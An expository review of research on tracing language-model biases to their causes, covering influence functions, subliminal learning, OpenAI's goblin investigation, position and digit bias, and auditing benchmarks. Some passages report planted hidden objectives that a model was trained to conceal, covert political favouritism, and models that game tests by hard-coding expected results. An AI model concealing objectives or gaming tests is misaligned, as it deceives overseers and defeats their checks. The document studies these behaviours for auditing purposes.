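Of the 100 examples that attribution ranked highest, 61 were planted in Llama's case and 67 in Gemma's, compared with the one or two expected in a random selection. But removing those 100 examples eliminated the added bias only in Gemma. In Llama, the remaining 89 planted examples were apparently enough to sustain nearly all of it. Even this is uncertain, because removing examples by text similarity took 50 planted examples out of Llama's data and the gap grew to 0.28. Without repeated runs, or a comparison with removing 100 examples at random, it is hard to tell how much of any change is noise.

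A planted bias is also easier to find than a natural one, since 150 similar examples stand out in a small dataset. Jiao and colleagues found that attribution methods became much worse at detecting unsafe chat examples when the harmless data included safe replies to similar requests. Biased and unbiased sentences about doctors may resemble each other at least as closely as those safe and unsafe examples did.

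Attempts to trace a natural bias back to pre-training have so far produced only anecdotal evidence. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends the influence function formula to cover both stages of training. In one example, a model with 3 billion weights had produced a racist comment about Asians on request, and the top-ranked document was a joke definition that mixes remarks about Chinese food with ethnic stereotypes. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method scores only documents that a similarity search has already selected, so the top result was almost certain to be about the same subject, and nobody retrained the model without that document to test its effect.

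The strongest evidence about natural bias comes from an experiment that doesn't need influence scores. The word counts by Yahia and colleagues and by Thaler and colleagues left open whether changing the text would change the stereotype. In *Rewriting History* (2025), researchers swapped the gender of the pronouns in pre-training documents that mention stereotyped professions, then trained models of two sizes on the edited text. Both models became less biased, for male-stereotyped and female-stereotyped professions alike, and the model with 1 billion weights, which was the more biased, improved more. The pronouns in those documents are therefore at least part of the cause. Because the experiment treats all the documents as one group, it avoids the problem of redundancy but doesn't show which documents mattered.

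### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All of these searches are easier if the responsible text has some visible connection to the bias. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a bias from text with no such connection, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their experiment. A teacher model receives an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then continues sequences of numbers, like "845, 778, 982". A student model is fine-tuned on these numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers "cat", and in other replies it writes things like "Purrfect!" The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

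This happens only under narrow conditions. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), the teacher and the student must start from the same weights. The instruction about cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher tends to produce, in a way that depends on the details of its network. A student that started from the same weights can associate that change with cats, but to a different network it is only noise. Shuffling the numbers destroys the signal, as does paraphrasing when the data is text. Preferences for some animals transfer much better than preferences for others.

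*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect also depends on LoRA, the lighter form of fine-tuning that Itzhak and colleagues used. That argument concerns open models, but outsiders can't check whether it holds for GPT-4.1 because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

The signal is concentrated in a few tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compares how likely each token is for a model with the trait and for a neutral one. Five tokens per sequence accounted for about 67% of the total difference in data from a teacher that liked owls, and 71% in data from a teacher inclined to give malicious answers. Earlier work had found that students still acquire the trait when they train only on tokens where differently biased teachers would make different choices. But finding these tokens requires a copy of the teacher and a suspicion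 about the trait, because someone reading the data would see only numbers.

None of these experiments transmitted a social stereotype, and transfer requires the models to share starting weights, which rules out most accidental transfer between companies. The condition is easier to meet within a company, where developers often build several models on the same base and train new ones on text written by older ones. Influence functions might detect data that transmits a bias this way, since they compare gradients rather than meanings, but a high score for a list of numbers would be hard to interpret.

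Reading the training data can also mislead. OLMo 3 shifted towards female characters when it was trained on example answers, but word counts in those answers showed little sign of the shift. If a reward causes the bias, the biased text may not exist until the model starts producing it.

### OpenAI's goblin investigation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) is the most detailed public account of a company tracing a model's habit to a reward. The habit was using goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in metaphors. This quirk is not a bias against anyone, but it arose in the same training process as more serious biases.

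The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed several mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in a check of the model's verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This did not seem alarming at the time. With GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures became much more common, and OpenAI looked for a cause.

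The first clue came from usage records. ChatGPT users could choose a personality called "Nerdy", whose instructions told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". It produced about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. If the habit had come only from trends in internet writing, it should have been spread more evenly across personalities.

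The instructions explained some of the playfulness, but not why mentions of goblins had become more common from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore examined the reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers to the same task and a reward score determines which ones to encourage. OpenAI compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

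That figure measures how often the reward favoured creatures, not how strongly. Even a weak preference may be enough to cause the bias, because reinforcement learning can magnify it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that a slight preference for longer answers in the data became a much stronger one in the trained model. The comparison also doesn't show that the word "goblin" itself earned the higher score, because an answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways too. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the same answer and scoring both versions would test this.

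#### The spread to other prompts

A third of the goblin mentions appeared outside the Nerdy personality, although the reward applied only within it. OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the Nerdy instructions, and found that they grew by nearly the same proportion in both cases. It concludes that the habit transferred from responses with the instructions to responses without them.

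Later training could then reinforce a habit that the reward has encouraged. Developers reuse some of a model's answers as fine-tuning examples, so the habit can enter the data and become stronger in the next model. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It later found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons too, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

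OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

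There is strong evidence that the reward was a source of the habit, because the habit was concentrated in the setting where the reward applied, the reward favoured it, and it grew during that training. But OpenAI doesn't report results for a model trained without the reward, which would be the direct test. Results from GPT-5.5 don't show how much the reused answers contributed either, because OpenAI doesn't specify whether the Nerdy reward was also part of that model's training.

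OpenAI's evidence comes from usage records, comparisons of rewards, mention rates during training and a search of the fine-tuning data. OpenAI describes no analysis of the model's internals, so the mechanism of the spread remains unexplained. One possibility is that training raised the logit of "goblin" by a similar amount whatever the prompt. Adding 1 to the logit of a rare word multiplies its probability by about 2.7 in any context, so mentions would grow by the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. Another possibility is that training strengthened a general tendency to use whimsical metaphors, which other prompts also elicit to a lesser degree.

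These explanations make different predictions. If training made the word "goblin" itself more likely, it should appear more often even in unrelated text such as tax forms. If training strengthened whimsy, other whimsical expressions should also have become more common, including ones the reward never favoured. The mentions of raccoons and pigeons fit the second explanation slightly better, unless the reward favoured them directly. Researchers could look for features that became more active during training and test whether suppressing them removes mentions of goblins, raccoons or both. If the cause is a general tendency towards whimsy, filtering out creature words would not prevent it from appearing in other forms.

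OpenAI traced the bias to a probable origin in training and acted on it without knowing which parts of the model were involved, whereas the circuit studies found connections that affect a bias but did not examine the training data behind it.

### What outsiders can investigate

Users noticed the goblins too, and anyone with access to ChatGPT could have counted how often they appeared under different personalities. That would probably have revealed the link to the Nerdy personality. The rest of the investigation required the reward scores, answers generated during training, intermediate versions of the model and the fine-tuning data, all of which are private.

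If a model's weights are public but its training data is secret, outsiders can patch activations and look for features. They can also calculate the test gradient in the influence formula, but without the training examples they can't calculate the training gradients to compare it with.

One alternative is to study public data and rewards as stand-ins. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested whether people prefer answers that agree with the user, using three public collections of human preferences between answers. The share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Because the results vary this much, none of the collections is a safe guide to what a company's private data contains.

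Public reward models, which are networks trained to score answers as human raters would, vary even more. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) finds that, for a substantial share of prompts, they give higher average scores to answers that accept a user's misconception than to answers that correct it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested how often five such models' judgements change from correct to incorrect when the user suggests a wrong answer. On one set of questions, the rates ran from 11.7% to 58.4%. Rewards of this kind can therefore favour agreement, but the rate for the reward used to train a particular commercial assistant could fall anywhere in that range or outside it.

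Outsiders can also build a reward and observe its effects. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with scores from an automated judge, whose instructions either emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness or played them down. After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the instructions emphasised these values than when they played them down. The researchers had selected 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect; values chosen at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. The wording of a judge's instructions can therefore cause this bias, at least in one small model, but only a company can check whether its own instructions caused it.

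A bias is easier to trace in a fully open model because its training data is public. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) present a tool that searches trillions of tokens of training text for passages that match a model's output word for word. They warn against treating a match as a cause, and a document the model doesn't quote may have influenced it more than one it does. Researchers can get stronger evidence by editing the documents and training again from a public checkpoint, as in the experiment with swapped pronouns. This can establish what caused a bias in the open model, but a commercial model with the same bias may have acquired it from different text or from a reward.

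## Two biases whose causes have been traced further

Researchers have connected the mechanism to its origin more closely for two biases that do not involve social groups. Position bias is a model's tendency to give text more or less weight depending on where the text appears in the prompt. Digit bias is the overuse of small digits in numerical answers.

### How early tokens gain influence

The best-known form of position bias is called "lost in the middle". When only one of the documents given to a model contains the answer, the model does best if that document comes first or last. *Make Position Uninformative* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open model Vicuna-7B, given 20 documents, answered 58.0% of questions correctly when the right document was first or last, and 46.7% when it was tenth.

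*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces part of this bias to the causal mask, the rule that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose a network has three tokens and two layers, and each token divides its attention equally among the tokens it can attend to. Token 1 attends only to itself, token 2 gives half its attention to each of the first two tokens, and token 3 gives a third to each of the three. After one layer, position 3 holds an equal mixture of all three tokens.

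In the second layer, position 3 again takes a third from each position, but positions 2 and 3 already contain some of token 1. The shares of the original tokens in the final mixture are:

token 1: ⅓ × (1 + ½ + ⅓) = 11/18 ≈ 61%

token 2: ⅓ × (0 + ½ + ⅓) = 5/18 ≈ 28%

token 3: ⅓ × (0 + 0 + ⅓) = 2/18 ≈ 11%

In this network, three two-step routes lead from token 1 to position 3, compared with two from token 2 and one from token 3 itself. This difference doesn't depend on the tokens' content or on any built-in preference for token 1.

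Wu and colleagues prove a general version for attention without positional encodings. After t + 1 layers, the influence of any token j other than the first on a later position is at most

C · (1 − (j − 1)ε)^t

Here C is a constant below 1, and ε is a lower limit on the attention weights, which stay above zero as long as the network's own weights are bounded. The whole bound shrinks exponentially as the network gets deeper, so the first token ends up with nearly all the influence. Letting each token attend to only a fixed number of recent tokens slows this but doesn't stop it.

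Positional encodings, which tell the model how far apart tokens are, work against the mask. The simplest kind subtracts a fixed penalty m from the attention score for every token of distance, before the scores become weights. Over several layers, the influence of a token at distance x is then roughly proportional to

(number of routes) × e^(−mx)

The number of routes grows with distance while the other factor shrinks, so influence peaks at an intermediate distance of about x = t/(e^m − 1). With m = 0.8, as in the experiments, the peak is between one and two tokens back in a three-layer network and about eight tokens back in an eleven-layer one. RoPE, a popular rotary encoding, has a similar but much weaker effect.

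To test the theory, Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks to find a label. Each input had eight items with labels, followed by a query that belonged to the same class as one of the items. During training, the matching item was equally likely to be in any position. Each test sequence had the same item in two places with the correct label in only one of them, so any difference in accuracy between the two arrangements came from position. Deeper networks favoured earlier positions more strongly whichever encoding they used, though both encodings reduced the preference. This is causal evidence, because the researchers varied the depth and the encoding, and the training data favoured no position.

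But these networks were biased towards the start and did not show the lost-in-the-middle effect. The U-shaped curve appeared only when the matching item in training was always first or last, and only in networks with a positional encoding. Without an encoding, the network learned a bias towards the first position but not the last, so the mask alone explains only the bias towards the start.

### Residual connections and the other half of the curve

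The theorem leaves out the residual stream, which lets each position keep its own content from one layer to the next. Suppose that each position in the example keeps half of what it had and takes the other half from attention:

| Share of the final mixture | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers, attention only | 61% | 28% | 11% |
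| Two layers, half residual | 32% | 24% | 44% |

The last row forms a U. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) works out this calculation for any depth and argues that the U exists before training. Chowdhury nudged the input at each position of a 24-layer Qwen2 network with random weights and measured how far the final activations moved. The activations were most sensitive to inputs at the two ends, and removing RoPE made almost no difference. The ratio of highest to lowest sensitivity was about 100 in the random network and about 1,000 in the trained version, so pre-training had not flattened the curve.

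*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea on ten trained models and three collections of text. The researchers predicted how much influence each position has, then measured how far, on average, that influence would have to move to match the real profile. With attention alone, the distance was 62% of the length of the text. With an equal mix of attention and the residual stream, as in the table, it was still 60%, because over dozens of layers even this mix shifts influence to the first token. The distance fell to 9% when they used each layer's actual balance between the two.

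For some models, Herasimchyk and colleagues made these predictions without information about the text's content. They also strengthened or weakened the attention blocks in six models, and the theory correctly predicted the direction of change in all 24 comparisons. Predicting these changes is a stronger test than matching a curve. However, the balance in each layer comes from a trained model, so their account of the architecture includes something that training determined.

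Both studies measure sensitivity, but neither shows that it determines whether a model finds an answer. An untrained network has a U-shaped sensitivity curve but can't answer any questions. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the preference for recent words grows from layer to layer, while the slight preference for early words fades. This is in some tension with the theorem but need not contradict it, since it describes single layers of a trained model rather than the accumulated effect of all of them. The same study found that the profiles hardly changed when the words were scrambled (a correlation above 0.99), which supports the view that they don't depend on meaning.

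### What training adds to position bias

The causal mask can't be the whole explanation, because some models without one also favour the beginning of a text. These include some dense retrievers, which are search models that turn each document into a list of numbers and compare it with the query. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) fine-tuned eight dense retrievers, some with causal masks and some without, on four sets of about 41,000 examples. The relevant passage was at the beginning of the documents in one set, in the middle in another and at the end in a third. The fourth set had equal shares of all three.

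In all eight models, the preference followed the training data. When ModernBERT-base had trained on beginnings, its score for the worst position was 43% below that for the best, but after balanced training the difference was 9%. Across the models and tests, balanced data reduced the sensitivity to position by 56% to 87%. Since only the data differed between runs, this is causal evidence about fine-tuning in search models, but not in models that write text.

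Ma and colleagues provide a similar result for language models, along with a formula for what the data teaches. An ideal reader that has learned from many stacks of documents would judge the document in slot j by

log r(j) = log π(j) + log [ F₁(x) / F₀(x, j) ] + constant

r(j) is the probability that slot j holds the answer, and π(j) is how often slot j held the answer in training. F₁(x) is how common documents like x are among those that contain answers, and F₀(x, j) is how common they are among the irrelevant documents in slot j. Search engines put the most relevant-looking results first, so the irrelevant documents near the top look most like answers. Suppose documents of a certain kind make up 60% of the documents that contain answers, 30% of the irrelevant documents in slot 1 and 10% of those in slot 20. The ratio F₁/F₀ is then 2 in slot 1 and 6 in slot 20, so the ideal reader should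 give the same document three times as much weight in slot 20 as in slot 1.

They tested this by fine-tuning Vicuna-7B on the same questions and answers in different arrangements. Putting the most misleading documents first tilted accuracy towards the end, and reversing the order tilted it back. Always placing the answer late had the strongest effect. They then shuffled the documents and trained the model to give the answer it would have given after reading the right document alone:

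| Position of the right document | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 58.0% | 49.1% | 46.7% | 48.2% | 58.0% |
| Accuracy after | 55.1% | 57.0% | 61.1% | 64.5% | 65.7% |

The dip disappeared, but accuracy now rose towards the end. Ma and colleagues attribute the remaining slope to RoPE, because making neighbouring tokens appear closer together flattened the curve. The same change deepened the dip in the original model. The mask still gave early tokens the same extra attention, but the attention heads that retrieve the answer came to rely more on content and less on position. The training therefore outweighed the architectural bias without removing it.

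Results from newer models are consistent with this account. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) finds nearly uniform performance across positions in DeepSeek-V4. Qwen3-30B-MoE's performance is almost uniform in English but fluctuates noticeably in Arabic, Japanese and Spanish. The mask is the same in every language, so the architecture alone can't explain the difference. The model may recognise relevant content less reliably in languages that were less common in its training data, which would give position more influence on its output.

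There is also less direct evidence about pre-training. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports that further pre-training on long texts shrank the dip in the model Hunyuan-A13B. This makes Chowdhury's valley seem less persistent, at least when measured by how well a model predicts the right answer. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) reports that the U-shaped pattern emerges when models are trained from scratch on two memory tasks together, one requiring short-term recall and the other long-term recall. Rewards may also contribute, since *One Bias After Another* finds position bias in strong reward models.

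### Why models write too many ones

In many collections of real-world numbers, small digits are the most common first digits. Benford's law gives the probability that a number starts with the digit d:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30% of numbers start with 1 and under 5% start with 9. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found that the digits in OLMo 2's pre-training text follow this pattern closely. They then tested six open models on seven kinds of mathematical problem, chosen so that every digit from 0 to 9 was equally common in the correct answers. The models wrote too many small digits. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits, compared with 10% in the correct answers.

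The skew was much stronger in the first wrong digit of each incorrect answer, which followed Benford's law closely. This makes sense if the model falls back on what is common in text when its calculation gives no clear result. For example, a Llama model that had to double the last number in a list ending "1.81, 8.26" took the last number to be 1.81.

Shao and colleagues looked for the source with the logit lens, which converts the residual stream after each layer into scores for the next token, as if that layer were the last. Among uncertain answers, the preference for small digits emerged mainly in the final layers. There, the digits favoured by the residual stream closely matched those favoured by the MLP blocks but barely matched those favoured by attention. They also scored every MLP neuron by which digits its output promotes. Summed over the whole model, these scores had a correlation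 of 0.949 with the digit frequencies in the training text.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because there are only ten digits and any two quantities that decline from small digits to large ones will correlate strongly. The text also came from OLMo 2's training data, while the neuron plots and pruning experiments cover Llama 2, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Mistral, which were trained on other text. Their training data probably has the same skew because Benford's law is so widespread, but nobody counted the digits in it.

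#### Removing the neurons

To test whether the neurons matter, Shao and colleagues switched off the 0.01% that most strongly favoured the digit 1, and only while the model was writing digits. These are the results for simple equations such as "Solve 33*r = 8*r - 137 + 712 for r":

| Model | Share of 1s before | Share of 1s after | Answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 16.21% | 12.98% | 0.76% | +0.49 |
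| Mistral-7B | 14.49% | 10.87% | 1.94% | +0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.85% | 14.13% | 5.05% | +0.68 |
| Gemma2-9B | 11.04% | 10.98% | 2.14% | +0.29 |

The fall in the share of 1s is a causal result, but an unsurprising one, because the researchers had selected these neurons for promoting that digit. These neurons presumably also help the model write 1 when 1 is correct.

The evidence that digit bias causes wrong answers is weaker. In Qwen2.5, the intervention corrected 5.05% of the answers but raised accuracy by only 0.68 points, so it must have made about 4.4% wrong that had been right. Another set of figures in the paper shows accuracy falling by 0.39 points instead. In Gemma 2, the intervention corrected 2.14% of the answers, although the share of 1s hardly changed. Any small disturbance might correct some answers and make others wrong. Switching off the same number of random neurons would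 show how often this happens, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

The link from the training text to the bias is only a correlation. In their abstract, Shao and colleagues describe the pruning as causal evidence that the skew in pre-training can carry over into behaviour. They are more careful when discussing limitations, where they do not claim that the digit frequencies caused the bias and say that establishing this would require controlled changes to training.

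Benford's law doesn't explain every preference for particular numbers either. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), models had to choose a random integer between −10 and 10. Most favoured 3 and 7, with either sign, whereas Benford's law would predict a preference for 1. Kimi-K2.5 spread its choices almost evenly in English but always chose the same number in Chinese. Choosing a random number is a different task from doing arithmetic, and this preference may well have a different cause from the bias in arithmetic errors.

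### How complete these explanations are

A root-cause explanation has to pass tests of prediction, removal and prevention. The explanation of position bias does fairly well on prediction. The theory correctly predicted the direction of the effect when researchers rescaled attention, and the formula for training data did the same when they rearranged documents. The explanation does not yet predict how accurate a particular model will be at a particular position.

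Removal also works reasonably well. After the training on shuffled documents, general knowledge scores barely changed in Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, although Qwen2.5-7B lost 1.5 points on a set of long-input tasks. Prevention is only partly solved, because balanced data prevents much of the bias in search models during fine-tuning, but none of these studies pre-trained a full-size language model on rearranged text. Wu and colleagues point out that it is still unclear how important information is distributed across positions in natural language, so developers don't know what they would need to rearrange.

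Digit bias is further from meeting the standard. The explanation predicts which digits will be too common in wrong answers, but the repair makes many correct answers wrong, and nobody has tested whether training on text with evenly distributed digits would prevent the bias. The evidence on this last point is better for gender stereotypes about professions, because *Rewriting History* changed the training text by swapping pronouns. Digit bias has the advantage that researchers can directly read the output of a set of neurons and compare it with a count.

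### Why social stereotypes are harder to trace

The suspected causes of position bias and digit bias are simple to express mathematically. Position bias may come from the causal mask, which sets which tokens can attend to which others, and researchers can calculate the mask's effect in an untrained network. Digit bias may come from how often each of the ten digits appears in the training data, which they can count. A stereotype about doctors is harder to trace because it can enter a model through pronouns, names, job advertisements, jokes and novels, and no single count covers all of these.

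These two biases are also easier to measure than gender bias. Moving a document from first to tenth place doesn't change its content or the correct answer, and an arithmetic problem has one right answer whatever digits it contains. A gender bias score depends on which baseline researchers choose, and rewording alone can account for much of the score.

The biggest advantage is probably that researchers can vary the suspected cause on its own. They can remove a positional encoding, add layers or move the answer, and train a small network from scratch each time. A transformer has no comparable setting for gender, and a model needs to represent gender to use pronouns correctly.

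These differences are a matter of degree. OpenAI could trace the goblins to a probable cause because the word was easy to count and the reward applied to only one personality. Among stereotypes, the link between professions and pronouns comes closest to meeting these conditions, since English has few pronouns and a program can find and swap most of them. No short list of words identifies the stereotype that a nationality is lazy, so a developer who wanted to edit it out of the training text would first have to decide which passages express it.

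## Research that would connect mechanism to cause

Researchers can plant a bias in a model by training it on data they have chosen. They then know which passages caused the bias without having to search for them, so they can check whether their methods identify those passages. They call these models "model organisms", after the species that biologists keep for experiments.

### Models with planted causes

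Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic describe an auditing game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model on documents containing false claims about what reward models prefer, 52 in all according to *Diff Mining* (2026). One was that reward models score recipes higher for containing chocolate, even where chocolate is completely inappropriate. The researchers then trained the model to act on some of these supposed preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also acted on preferences that it had seen only in the documents, so a search through the rewarded answers alone would have missed part of the cause.

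Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. Only the fourth failed to find the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, describe teams identifying the objective by inspecting active sparse autoencoder features. But the successful teams also searched the training data and tried to provoke revealing answers. Because the fourth team lacked both weights and data, the game doesn't show which made the difference.

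Later benchmarks repeat the test on many models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours include subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and agreeing with users who are wrong. An AI agent questions each model and makes ten guesses at the planted behaviour, succeeding if any is right. With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the target model's internals. It used a second model to write many varied pieces of text for the target to continue.

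Sparse autoencoders helped little overall. On one model that expressed scepticism about AI regulation, they raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8, but two of the text-based tools reached 15. On models that cheat by writing the expected test results into their code, the autoencoder found a feature for the format of programming problems. The agent still had to think of the right hypothesis from that feature, and it kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

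Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested whether internal tools reveal anything that a model's answers don't. They trained 720 small models to follow hidden yes-or-no rules, such as whether to buy a car, that depended on one to four of ten listed attributes. An agent saw ten decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict other decisions. These are the results for models that had learned to give no explanation:

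| Information given to the agent | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% |
| With RelP | 79.7% |
| With sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% |
| With circuit tracing | 73.3% |

When models had learned to explain their rule honestly, an agent that read the explanations scored 81.8%, better than any internal tool. Zhong and colleagues also examined how each tool scored the attributes in the car task. Whether an attribute belonged to the hidden rule accounted for 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, but about 2% or less of the variation in the sparse autoencoder methods' scores. Like probes, the sparse autoencoder methods could detect that information was present, such as the car's colour, without showing whether the model used it in its decision.

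The benchmark closest to social bias is in *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026). They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give biased answers to medical exam questions, choosing rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients or low doses for Asian patients. An agent audited 163 such models, recovering the race bias most successfully and the age bias least. All three internal tools helped with race, but one of them, steering the model towards honesty, worsened the results for age.

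The more often a model's written reasoning openly used the bias, the more successful the agent tended to be without internal tools (a correlation of 0.79). This is discouraging for auditing natural biases like the one Karvonen and Marks found in hiring decisions, because the models' reasoning never mentioned that bias.

Planted biases may also be unrealistically easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) suggests that training on a narrow dataset shifts a model's activations in a way that overfits to that dataset. To test how much the training method matters, Szablewski and colleagues gave small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven methods that produced nearly the same strength of behaviour. They used an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations, to look for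 the quirks. The oracle led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% when the researchers had mixed the quirk into the model's ordinary preference training. They left sparse autoencoders out of the main results because the method gave so little valid signal.

All three 2026 benchmarks score investigators on finding a behaviour or a rule. None tests whether they can identify the training examples that produced it or predict what would happen without them, although the people who planted it could check both answers. Designers of a benchmark for root causes could hide biased examples among similar harmless ones, ask investigators to name the biased examples and the internal parts involved, and score the answers by retraining the model without the named examples.

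### Following features through training

Planted biases mostly enter a model during fine-tuning, whereas many stereotypes form early in pre-training. To study features that form then, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads activations from several checkpoints at once and describes them with a single list of features. Separate autoencoders would each produce their own list, with no guarantee that feature 500 in one corresponds to anything in another. For each checkpoint c, the crosscoder has its own encoder and decoder:

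a = ReLU(Σ x_c · W_enc,c + b_enc)

x̂_c = a · W_dec,c + b_dec,c

Here x_c is the activation at checkpoint c, and x̂_c is its reconstruction. The sum runs over all checkpoints, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The list a is the same for every checkpoint.

Bayazit and colleagues then estimated how much removing each feature would change the model's preference for a correct verb over an incorrect one. To compare checkpoints, they divided the size of a feature's effect at each checkpoint by the sum of its sizes at all of them. In Pythia 1B, a feature for plural nouns that refer to people had 0.02 of its total effect after 1 billion training tokens, 0.68 after 4 billion and 0.30 after 286 billion. It therefore became important for grammar between the first two checkpoints.

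Pythia's accuracy on these verbs rose from near chance to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. The model first relied on features for particular word fragments, such as "-ans", and later relied more on features for whole grammatical classes. New features kept appearing after accuracy had levelled off, so bias scores could also stay flat while the mechanism behind them changes.

The researchers studied grammar, but the method would transfer easily to gender bias. Someone could replace the two verbs with "he" and "she" and see which starts to matter first at the word "doctor", a "male" feature or a "high status" feature. A crosscoder for three checkpoints of a model with a billion weights takes about 12 hours to train on one A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. But it covers only one layer, and the shares don't reflect the direction of an effect, so a feature that favours "he"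 at one checkpoint and "she" at the next could get the same share at both.

Knowing only when a feature appears is also little help in identifying which data are responsible. Developers shuffle pre-training text, so what a model reads just before a feature appears looks much like what it reads at any other time. To identify the data responsible, researchers need to change the training as well as observe it.

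Biderman and colleagues argue that a science of AI should ask why a model developed a behaviour. They measure progress by three increasingly demanding abilities: predicting a property of a model before training ends, redirecting training that is going wrong, and designing training to produce a chosen property. One of their examples concerns neurons that respond to a single class of input. These neurons looked promising for interpretability until researchers found that they harmed performance. Later work explained them as leftovers from early training, an explanation nobody could have reached by studying the finished network alone.

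Researchers noticed that language models suddenly develop an internal representation of syntax shortly before their grammar improves. They then changed when the representation formed and confirmed that it led to the improvement. A similar experiment on bias would delay or suppress the "male" feature that activates on the word "doctor" during training, and test whether the model still develops a preference for "he".

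### Predicting what data will do to a trait

Influence functions connect training examples to outputs without identifying a mechanism. Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025), bring the model's internals into the prediction. The researchers prompted a model to display a trait, such as sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), and then to display its opposite. The difference between the average activations in the two sets of answers is the persona vector v. To predict what a dataset will do, they compared its answers with the model's own:

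predicted shift = average of [h(x, y) − h(x, y′)] · v / ‖v‖

Here y is the dataset's answer to prompt x, y′ is the answer the model would have given, and h is the average activation over an answer. If the dataset's answers lie further along the sycophancy direction than the model's own, fine-tuning on them should make the model more sycophantic.

In two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, how far activations moved along a trait's vector during fine-tuning correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the model later showed that trait. A measure computed from the fine-tuning data also predicted the trait before fine-tuning began. But vectors for the wrong trait had correlations of 0.34 to 0.86, so much of the predictive power was not specific to one trait.

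A prediction about a biased dataset's effect needs a comparison with fine-tuning on a neutral dataset, because some of the change may come from fine-tuning itself. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compares 24 versions of Qwen3-8B, each fine-tuned to have a different trait, by the direction in which their activations moved. About half of each movement lay along one direction shared by all 24, which seems to reflect fine-tuning in general. Even models with opposite traits moved in partly similar directions. Fine-tuning can also change a trait when the data contain no intended signal. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that preferences for particular animals drifted during such training, and that those with a higher initial probability fluctuated more.

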